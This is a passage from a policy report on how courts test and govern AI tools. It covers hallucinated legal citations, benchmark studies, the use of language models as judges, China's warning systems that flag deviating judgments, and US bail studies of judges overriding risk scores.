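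Newer models can produce more false citations than older ones. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that free ChatGPT users had received by default between late 2023 and late 2025. The share of false citations fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. A citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or its name and reference didn't match. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, but a court that had approved a product using GPT-4o would have had to repeat the test after a switch to GPT-5.1 to notice the increase.

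When a statute changes, lawyers have to update the agreed answers before anyone reruns the test. Suppose a legislature shortens the time limit for injury claims from six years to four, for accidents after 1 January. The test then needs questions about accidents before and after that date, because a tool that applied the new limit to every accident would get the earlier ones wrong.

The LexisNexis tool that Magesh and colleagues examined gave mixed results on questions like this. One answer correctly reflected Congress's amendment of a time limit and cited the updated section. But on abortion law, the tool applied a test that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited in support a real case that no court had overturned.

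### What published tests have found

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't select the ones that the tools failed. They took 40 word for word from an existing legal test set and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the rest. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal expertise marked every answer by hand.

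LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, answered about 20% accurately, mostly because over 60% of its answers were incomplete. About one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and a third of Westlaw's, contained a false statement or a claim that the cited source didn't support. All three tools made these errors less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

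LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The links led to real documents, but the answers could still be wrong. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the team had released its first results.

These results are for products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so the rates don't show how often the tools failed in everyday work.

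The best test from 2025 is Vals AI's *VLAIR*. US law firms contributed 200 questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who had produced them. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to a participant's press release on Business Wire. Vals AI believes these lawyers lost some marks because their shorter answers left out parts of the model answers. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types. Nearly all participants did worse when a question involved more than one jurisdiction.

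The rise from 65% in one study to 80% in the other isn't good evidence of progress, because the studies tested different products, asked different questions and marked the answers differently. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction to search, and it let companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major supplier took part and then kept its results private. Because companies with poor results can withdraw, the published scores may make the market look better than it is. A court could prevent this in its own purchases by making publication a condition of the tender.

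Errors still reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, or with one that no court noticed. None of these tests covered a drafting assistant built for courts, such as Learned Hand, so a court that buys one has to rely on its own testing or the supplier's.

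### Language models as judges

Some researchers have had models decide cases themselves. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that others had run on 31 US federal judges, this time with GPT-4o. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the original experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but failed.

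Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. The case involved a passenger injured in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend, according to Lawtee in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 and the judges had to choose which state's law applied. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law gave a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 was right every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

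A perfect score means that GPT-5 always gave the answer the researchers considered correct. This is convincing evidence that it got the law right for a firm rule, such as one that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under a standard, a court might instead have to decide which state has the closest connection to the dispute, and two careful judges could disagree without either being wrong.

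The same difficulty affects *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared sentences given by models and judges. Every model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study uses that average in place of the correct sentence, which is unknown. But if the judges share a bias, the average includes it, and a judge who departs from the average may have noticed something important about the case.

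Models also tend to agree with each other. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed much more than models did. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked 26 models and human participants 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked the people's but were more uniform, and more favourable to the government and to corporations. They also occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

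The case for preferring the model in the war crimes appeal is strong. A defendant shouldn't win because the file describes him kindly, and a judge who is swayed by such details may also be swayed by a defendant's looks or race. Litigants can also plan better when courts follow precedent.

But following precedent more closely does not always make for better judging. In his lecture on these experiments, Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School). Before following an earlier case, a judge must decide whether it covers the present one, and higher courts sometimes need to abandon a precedent that has produced bad results. Judges must also often assess people. A defendant's difficult childhood, for example, may matter to the sentence but not to whether the court has jurisdiction.

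Uniformity can also hide errors. When judges disagree about a legal question, an appeal court has a reason to settle it. If every judge relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistake, and no disagreement would alert the appeal court.

When courts design paired tests, the lawyers therefore have to decide which facts the law treats as irrelevant in each type of case, and record their reasons before they see the results. Identical treatment is a poor criterion for passing a tool where the law leaves room for discretion.

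### Who does the testing

The Australian state of Victoria shows how these decisions can end up with technical staff. Court Services Victoria, an independent public body, runs the state courts' technology and administration. Its AI Working Group evaluates tools and monitors pilots. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*, most of the group's 17 members work in IT or business transformation, although one is a tribunal member. The group is also fairly junior and has little decision-making power.

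The commission warns that technical staff may treat bias as a technical problem and overlook whether a party had a fair hearing. It recommends a technology and innovation committee with judges and other experts from every court. Each court and the state's main civil tribunal would also appoint a judicial officer or tribunal member to lead on AI, with enough time away from hearings to do the work. They would need that time because marking 149 outputs takes weeks, and a judge with a full list of cases couldn't supervise it properly. Funding may be a problem, as a similar committee closed in April 2024, which Court Services Victoria attributed to financial constraints.

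Before approving a product, Arizona's courts use a more detailed form, the *AI Tool/Product Evaluation Criteria & Questionnaire* (2025). It has questions about which model version the product uses, how it will be updated, how much in-house expertise it needs, and whether anyone has tested its answers and what they found. The form provides for a technical review and a legal review. But the legal review covers the contract terms and the supplier's policies, so a product could pass it without a lawyer reading any of its outputs.

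An in-house team knows local law and can read sealed material, which is one reason India's draft requires in-house audits. But small courts may struggle to hire a statistician or an engineer, and the team would be judging a product its own colleagues chose.

A shared national centre could test a common product once for every court, whereas in Victoria two courts and the tribunal each ran their own pilot of AI transcription. A centre could also collect enough guardianship files from different courts to draw useful conclusions about them. But it may miss differences in local law, and a mistake in its agreed answers would mislead every court that relied on them.

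Outside experts are more independent of the judges who bought the tool, and courts can hire them for a particular language or field of law. But some may also work for the suppliers. Vals AI, for example, discloses a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

Courts can combine these options. Each court could blind-review its own AI outputs, since these contain confidential material. A shared centre could maintain the paired cases and the fixed questions, and rerun them after every change. Outside experts could check the centre's work using invented files. Countries too small for a national centre could still share test questions where their laws are similar.

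## China: systems that warn judges when a judgment departs from similar cases

Chinese courts run software that checks whether judges treat like cases alike, much as the paired tests described above check AI tools. It compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and warns the judge, or the judge's superiors, when the result is unusual. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, called for such warnings in 2018 as part of a wider effort to make judgments consistent.

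### How the software produces a warning

The software extracts features from the case file, such as the charge, the amount stolen and whether the defendant confessed. It then retrieves past judgments with the same features, works out a range of expected results, and flags a draft judgment if its result falls outside that range.

The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender from 2025 or later for the second phase of the city's "digital court", describes the first steps. A language model extracts the claims and facts, and the system scores cases in a national database for similarity. Judges see only cases that score at least 70, with the best matches first and the matching passages highlighted. For three offences, including dangerous driving, the system also adjusts a baseline sentence for aggravating and mitigating facts and suggests a range. Eleven other models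 check the consistency of particular penalties, such as fines for fraud.

In an invented example, a defendant stole goods worth 30,000 yuan, confessed and repaid the owner. The software finds 200 earlier cases with these features. Their sentences average 14 months, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average) of 3 months. If the software flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average, the expected range is:

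14 ± 2 × 3 = 8 to 20 months

The judge's draft sentence is 6 months, so the software flags it. The judge may have been careless or corrupt, or the defendant may have stolen to pay for his child's emergency operation, a fact the software doesn't extract. Five of the 200 earlier defendants had a similar motive and received 5 to 7 months. In that case, the draft is normal and the warning is a false alarm. Widening the range of sentences the software accepts would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real errors.

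It is hard to know how many flags are justified. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI assistance for judges, used 460,486 records from China's public judgments website to predict sentences and find those that deviated. Legal experts examined two of the deviating cases, far too few to estimate an error rate.

### The rules of 2020 and 2022

In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on similar-case searches. It is not a judicial interpretation, the court's more formal kind of rule, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) points out. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2020), a judge must search for similar cases when:

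- someone has proposed sending the case to the specialised judges' meeting, which advises on difficult questions, or to the adjudication committee, which can decide the case;
- the principles for deciding the case are unclear or not yet uniform;
- a court president or division head, who supervises a group of judges, requires a search;
- other relevant circumstances apply.

The judge handling the case is responsible for the accuracy of the search results. The search starts with guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects, then moves to that court's other model cases, provincial reference cases, and judgments of the next higher court and the judge's own court. The judge can stop after finding a similar case in one category. Courts should refer to a similar guiding case unless later law conflicts with it, but other cases don't bind them. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment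 must state whether the court referred to it and why.

The court went further in May 2024 by requiring judges to search a national case database and rule in line with the similar cases in it, according to the National Law Review.

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) protects judges' authority more explicitly. Article 5 bars AI from ever deciding in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it. Every user may decline AI assistance or stop using it. Article 6 requires AI tools to be traceable and open to examination by the relevant authorities.

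But Article 10 lists deviation warnings under court management, while Article 8 lists the search for similar cases under help with deciding cases. A judge can clearly refuse to use the search tool, but may not be able to switch off a warning system that court managers run, because the managers may be its "users".

### What a warning leads to

The Shanghai tender and the Supreme People's Court's 2018 opinion on judges' responsibility for their cases (*关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见*) set out most of the consequences. Fan Chuanming's 2024 study of how digital systems expose judges to supervision (*被敞视的法官*) describes the automatic warnings to court leaders.

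| Event | Who learns of it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds a similar case | The judge | The judge can consult it |
| Software finds a problem in the wording of a document before the court sends it | The judge | The judge corrects it or ignores the alert; after 24 hours without a response, the court sends it anyway |
| The result may differ from those in similar cases | The panel or the judges' meeting | The judge prepares a search report and explains it |
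| A draft departs greatly from the software's model | The court president or division head | They can use their supervisory powers |
| A panel rejects the majority view of the judges' meeting | The division head and president | The panel records its reasons in the case system; the leaders may send the case to the adjudication committee |

The written reasons in the last row explain a disagreement with colleagues, not with software. Some foreign news reports in 2022 claimed that Chinese judges must give written reasons when they reject an AI recommendation. Neither the 2018 opinion nor the 2022 one imposes a general duty to do so.

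A warning can still lead to written reasons indirectly. Court leaders supervise "four types of cases", which *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases & Its Implications* (Finder and Papagianneas, 2022) describes as politically or socially sensitive. But under a 2015 opinion of the Supreme People's Court, one type consists of cases that may conflict with similar judgments of the same court or a higher one, so an ordinary theft case could qualify.

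In such a case, the leaders may read the file, ask for a search report and send the case to the judges' meeting, but they cannot change the result or order the judges to accept their view. If the meeting prefers 14 months for the theft, a panel that insists on 6 must record its reasons and may have to defend them before the adjudication committee. A panel that had chosen 14 months from the start would probably have avoided these steps.

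### Changes since 2023

The 2018 opinion stopped court leaders from approving judgments in most cases they had not heard. Since 2023 the courts have promoted a set of quality indicators and a system in which leaders review drafts. Fan (2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, warns that this kind of management may conflict with the principle that the judges who hear a case are responsible for deciding it. Where leaders review drafts, deviation warnings help them choose which ones to question.

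In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more work on digital courts, according to the Shanghai tender. Shanghai began in 2023 with software that supervises judges by warning them of flaws in their cases, and the new phase will give them more help deciding cases. An AI assistant will tell judges how many prompts they haven't answered. Another function will compare the results that different judges reach in related cases and warn of inconsistencies.

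Officials still describe these systems as support. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, said AI "does not take away judicial responsibility" and makes the process traceable. It also quotes a lawyer who fears that AI will miss the nuances of some cases.

### What is known about the effect on judges

The official documents describe what the courts want the software to do, but not how often judges change a draft because of it. Fan cites figures showing that 3,256 courts had systems that automatically suggested similar cases by the end of 2021, but these figures don't cover deviation warnings. Fan bases the argument that judges feel pressure to conform on official documents and the philosopher Michel Foucault's theory of surveillance, not on interviews with judges.

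Public opinion research doesn't fill this gap. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* describes a survey of roughly 1,000 internet users and interviews with more than 100 people seeking legal aid. These people can describe their experience of digital courts, but they don't see what happens when a judge receives a warning.

Foreign commentators mostly draw conclusions from the courts' aims and structure. Stern, Liebman and colleagues caution in *Automating Fairness?* that growing interest in government by algorithm may be connected with attacks on judicial authority. A response in the Supreme People's Court Monitor argues that the main reason for similar-case searches is probably administrative consistency, not respect for precedent. This fits the 2018 opinion, which puts deviation warnings in a section on supervision and discipline.

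Press claims need more caution. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (Chen) reports that, according to the Supreme People's Court, AI has a role in every verdict, but that role could be as small as organising the file.

Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and argue that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" have very different meanings. The same seems true of "traceability". In CEPEJ's guidelines it mainly lets a court check its software, but in the 2018 opinion it also lets court leaders check judges.

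### Equal treatment and the pressure to conform

A defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (Wu Yuhao, 2021) examined nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, a few departed from it significantly, and fewer still did so for several offences. Wu proposes concentrating on these outliers and leaving the other judges' discretion alone. His results support a narrow warning system better than one that flags every unusual draft.

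Warnings may also expose corruption. If a bribed judge gives a violent offender probation, an automatic alert can reach someone who would not otherwise have read the judgment. But a judge who knows the expected range can take a bribe to impose a sentence at the low end of that range without triggering a warning, such as 9 months instead of 14 in the theft example.

Similar cases can show a new judge a relevant law or an argument they had overlooked. For this, the judge needs the cases and their reasoning, and an alert to the division head adds little.

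In *论数字法院*, Jia Yu (2024) argues for continuous quality checks and risk warnings, provided that judges remain in charge and the models are reliable. Fan doubts that judges can stay in charge in practice while court leaders appraise them by numbers. He argues that a judge concerned about appraisal does best to use less discretion and follow formal standards, which saves time and avoids liability. He also quotes a book on Shanghai's online case system that treats guides for similar cases as the standard for deciding whether a judge made an error.

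The pressure can also change the standard. Suppose the theft sentences follow a bell curve, and every judge who receives a warning switches to the average of 14 months. If the court recalculates the range from the new sentences, the range narrows from 8–20 months to about 8.8–19.2. After another round it is about 9.3–18.7. A sentence of 8½ months, which would not have triggered a warning at first, now does, although neither the law nor the crime has changed. Real judges won't all respond this way. A court can avoid the problem by excluding sentences that judges changed after a warning when it recalculates the range.

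The range can also reflect, from the start, the biases in past judgments discussed above. If courts have sentenced rural defendants more harshly, the software may flag a judge who sentences them like everyone else.

### When a duty to give reasons becomes a penalty

Judges already have to explain their decisions to the parties. In the theft case, the judge should mention the child's operation in the judgment anyway, so adding a note that cites that paragraph takes almost no extra work. The note could also show the developers that the software misses the defendant's motive.

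If judges must file a separate report to defend each draft the software flags, disagreeing with it takes more time than following it, even when every explanation is accepted. Suppose a judge decides 300 cases a year, the software flags 10% of the drafts, and the report and meeting for each flagged draft take 40 minutes in total. Defending all 30 drafts would take 20 hours, while moving the sentences into the expected range would take almost no time.

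A duty to give reasons therefore becomes a penalty when departing from similar cases takes noticeably more work than following them. Even if the extra work is slight, the duty can penalize judges if their explanations go to someone who controls their careers or if a court counts the explanations as defects. Under the 2018 opinion, judges who rule lawfully should not face liability, but a poor appraisal can harm them without any finding of liability.

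CEPEJ's guidelines would spare judges this duty. A court that wants to learn from disagreements could instead ask a random sample of judges for brief reasons, including judges who followed the software. The burden would then not depend on what the judge decided, and the court might also find judges who had accepted a suggestion without checking it.

### The same log can test a tool or rate a judge

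One of the tools planned in Shanghai's tender will draft rulings in labour disputes and record how often judges accept the drafts and what they change, so that developers can improve the templates. For example, if judges rejected 40% of the drafts on severance pay but only 5% of the others, the severance template would probably have a fault.

Sorting the same data by judge can mislead. A judge with 80 severance cases and 20 others would reject about 33 of 100 drafts, while a colleague with the opposite mix would reject about 12. An appraiser who saw only the totals might conclude that the first judge was difficult, although both judges reacted to the same faulty template in the same way.

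The Supreme People's Court's further opinion on judicial responsibility, *关于深化司法责任制综合配套改革的实施意见* (2020), makes this a practical risk. It encourages courts to collect appraisal data automatically from the case system, and appraisals affect judges' promotion, pay and removal. It lists the quantity, quality, efficiency and effect of a judge's work as subjects for appraisal. It doesn't mention the acceptance of AI drafts, but doesn't prohibit courts from counting it.

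Logs can protect judges too. The 2018 opinion requires court leaders to record their supervision of a case in the system, and judges to record any interference. Without those entries, a leader could press a judge for a result in private and deny it later. A court that stops recording how judges use AI should therefore keep these entries.

### The French ban and other safeguards

In France, Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. The ban accompanied the release of court decisions as open data, and one concern was that litigants would use profiles of judges to seek out favourable ones.

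Fan notes that researchers, lawyers and businesses in China can build such profiles, or "judge portraits", from public data. But the French ban mainly addresses the reuse of published judgments. It doesn't stop superiors from appraising judges, and it doesn't obviously prevent a court from studying its own override logs. The ban also disadvantages defendants, because a study like Wu's could be unlawful in France if it used judges' names to compare their sentences. The public would then find it harder to discover that some judges were consistently harsher than others.

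A better rule for override logs would restrict who may use the data and for what purpose. As with prompts and drafts, an independent auditor could hold the full log, and court leaders would see only results without names, sorted by tool and type of case. The rule would also forbid using override rates to appraise or discipline judges. India's draft, by comparison, bans only the use of AI to monitor judges. Access also has to be restricted technically, because a written rule offers little protection if the administrators who appraise judges can open the database.

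Full anonymity would make the log useless for investigating corruption. The auditor could identify a judge if there is separate evidence of wrongdoing, such as a suspicious payment, and an independent body approves. A high override rate alone shouldn't be enough, because it may reflect a faulty tool or an unusual set of cases.

Removing judges' names from a report hides very little in a small court. If only two judges hear juvenile cases, each can work out the other's figures. The auditor could combine data from several courts or wait until enough judges have used the tool.

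## United States bail decisions: what happens when judges override a risk score

The Chinese documents do not show whether judges who ignore a warning decide better or worse than judges who follow it. Researchers in the United States have studied this in bail decisions, where a judge sets the conditions for releasing someone awaiting trial. Many American courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation, so researchers can compare the recommendation with the judge's decision and with what the defendant did next.

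### What counts as an override

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers tested in Dane County, Wisconsin, produces three scores. Two rate the risks of a missed court date and a new crime on six levels, and the third flags a risk of new violent crime. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender.

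A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the recommendation was either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the formula also reflects the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. Two counties could therefore give the same defendant identical scores but different recommendations.

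Researchers count overrides in different ways. Suppose the tool recommends release, the judge sets bail at $500 and the defendant pays it the same day. The Dane County researchers would count this as an override because the judge required cash. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who studied a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, would count it as agreement because the defendant went free.

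Pretrial officers can also override the tool before the judge does, according to Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who follows that recommendation departs from the algorithm on a colleague's advice. To interpret overrides, a court needs to log the tool's recommendation, any change by staff, the judge's order and whether the defendant left jail.

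### Kentucky: a default that judges often ignored

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* A 2011 reform, House Bill 463, gave the scores more weight by calling for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. Judges could override this default but had to give a reason, as *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* describes.

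Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the reform's initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016, that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and that judges faced no penalties for ignoring them.

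The duty to give reasons didn't stop judges from departing. It may have discouraged some of them, but these figures can't show how many, because the same law introduced both the duty and the default.

Overrides also differed by race. In a 2019 study, the economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate rating and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Moderate is a broad category, so part of the gap could reflect differences in defendants' charges or records. Even so, the finding shows how a uniform default can have unequal effects if judges depart from it selectively.

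Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. Kentucky judges received the same risk predictions throughout the study period, 2011 to 2013, but the reform added recommendations in some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in relative terms. For example, if judges would have set lenient bail in 30 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they would set it in about 39 to 42 with it.

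Albright's result is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's much smaller figure. They measured release among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, while Albright measured bail decisions in borderline cases. Some defendants who received lenient bail would have paid cash bail and gone free anyway.

### The Dane County trial

To find out what a recommendation changes, researchers need to compare similar cases in which judges do and don't see it. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges in the Dane County trial received the PSA in some cases but not others, and they could accept, modify or ignore its recommendation. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this assignment as essentially random.

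Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge was more lenient than the tool | 195 | 162 |
| Judge was harsher than the tool | 89 | 70 |
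| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But judges agreed with the tool 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation. A court that had data only from cases where judges saw the recommendation might think the tool had influenced three-quarters of the decisions. The share of defendants who received cash bail barely changed, because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient.

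The trial also tested whether judges became more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error when a judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or required cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind of error cannot be observed in any single case, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

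Random assignment can show how a risk score changes the number of errors judges make, but not the total number of errors. In an invented example, judges decide the cases of two similar groups of 1,000 defendants, one with the score and one without, and grant 750 signature bonds in each. Without the score, 150 of the 750 miss court and 600 appear. With it, 130 miss court and 620 appear. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have appeared on a signature bond, so the judges with the score imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer of these people. They also gave signature bonds to 20 fewer people who missed court, which makes about 40 fewer errors in all.

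In the real trial, seeing the recommendation did not change the judges' error rate. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, for both missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved without it. A large language model making the decisions also did worse than the judges, but the paper is from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

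With fewer than 2,000 cases, the trial could have missed a small improvement. The analysis left out other release conditions, such as monitoring, drug tests and stay-away orders, which the recommendation may have influenced. It also assumed that the recommendation affected defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be wrong if a defendant behaved differently after a judge mentioned a high score. Other judges might also respond differently to the recommendation. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how various biases in judges would change the measured effect.

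### Whether judges who override do better than the algorithm

The mid-Atlantic city provides more data on individual judges. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. The detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same headline findings.

Judges in this city received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

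A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one simply because more people are free to commit it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

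A positive difference means that the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and we don't know how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers fitted a line through the results of more and less lenient judges and extended it to estimate what would happen if judges released every defendant below a given score.

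The study found that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the judges' detentions prevented less misconduct than random detentions would have.

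These estimates depend heavily on the fitted line. Without it, and without using the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still gives a share of at least 87%. The 69% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

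The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest, and for defendants who were similar on the factors in the score, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

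The two studies' findings need not conflict, although the Dane County tool did worse than judges and the mid-Atlantic city's tool did better than most of them. The studies tested different tools and measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as issued, including its tendency to recommend cash bail. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for leniency and tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them.

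Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the report before the hearing, whereas judges in Dane County decided at a hearing. The hearing may have given the Dane County judges more useful information to weigh against the score.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate says little about the quality of a court's decisions. A low rate may mean that the tool is good and judges rarely need to correct it, or that judges accept its errors without noticing. Suppose two courts each use a tool in 1,000 cases and override it in 40:

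| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides that correct a wrong recommendation | 35 | 35 |
| Overrides that replace a right recommendation | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations that judges accept | 5 | 165 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 10 | 170 |

Both courts have an override rate of 4%, but court B makes 17 times as many wrong decisions. Its judges may suffer from automation bias, or the file may not contain the facts they needed to spot the errors. If the judges had chosen their 40 overrides at random, they would have corrected about 8 wrong recommendations and overridden 32 right ones. The court would then have made 224 wrong decisions, more than if it had followed the tool every time.

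A court can tell these situations apart by checking recommendations that judges accepted. If a reviewer rechecked 50 from each court, the sample from court B would contain about nine errors, and the one from court A would probably contain none. This works for a draft order with a false precedent, because the reviewer can look the precedent up, but not for a bail decision, because the reviewer can't know how a detained defendant would have behaved. For bail decisions, a court could withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

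The bail studies show that recommendations influence judges, but they don't prove automation bias. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Defendants just above and below that line had nearly the same detailed score, so the recommendation itself probably caused much of the drop. Yet the same judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. To detect automation bias, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how often judges accepted them. Courts could test for it in training, using invented files with planted errors.

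Research on judges who use language models has not yet shown what happens when they override the tool. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant that researchers built with Pakistan's judiciary, involving 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts. The researchers randomly gave some judges the assistant with training tailored to it, others AI with general training, and the rest general training alone. Judges with tailored training were more likely to adopt the assistant. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a large language model before the trial, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Comparing the three groups shows what access and training change, but not how often a judge noticed a wrong answer.

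### Blame and time

A judge who releases a defendant despite a high score risks public blame for any new crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would not have committed one.

Albright's Kentucky research supports the idea that recommendations change who takes the blame. Judges set more lenient bail when a lenient recommendation was added to an unchanged risk prediction, which should not have happened if recommendations only informed them about risk. It is what we would expect if following a recommendation also reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. But judges may instead have treated the recommendation as a convenient default, or as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

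In the mid-Atlantic study, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Misconduct among the people they released did not measurably change. These judges may have feared blame, or the recent case may have made violence seem more likely than it was.

Following a score may not always protect a judge from criticism. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of scores, points out that a score can misrepresent risk and so undermine the legitimacy of an official who relies on it.

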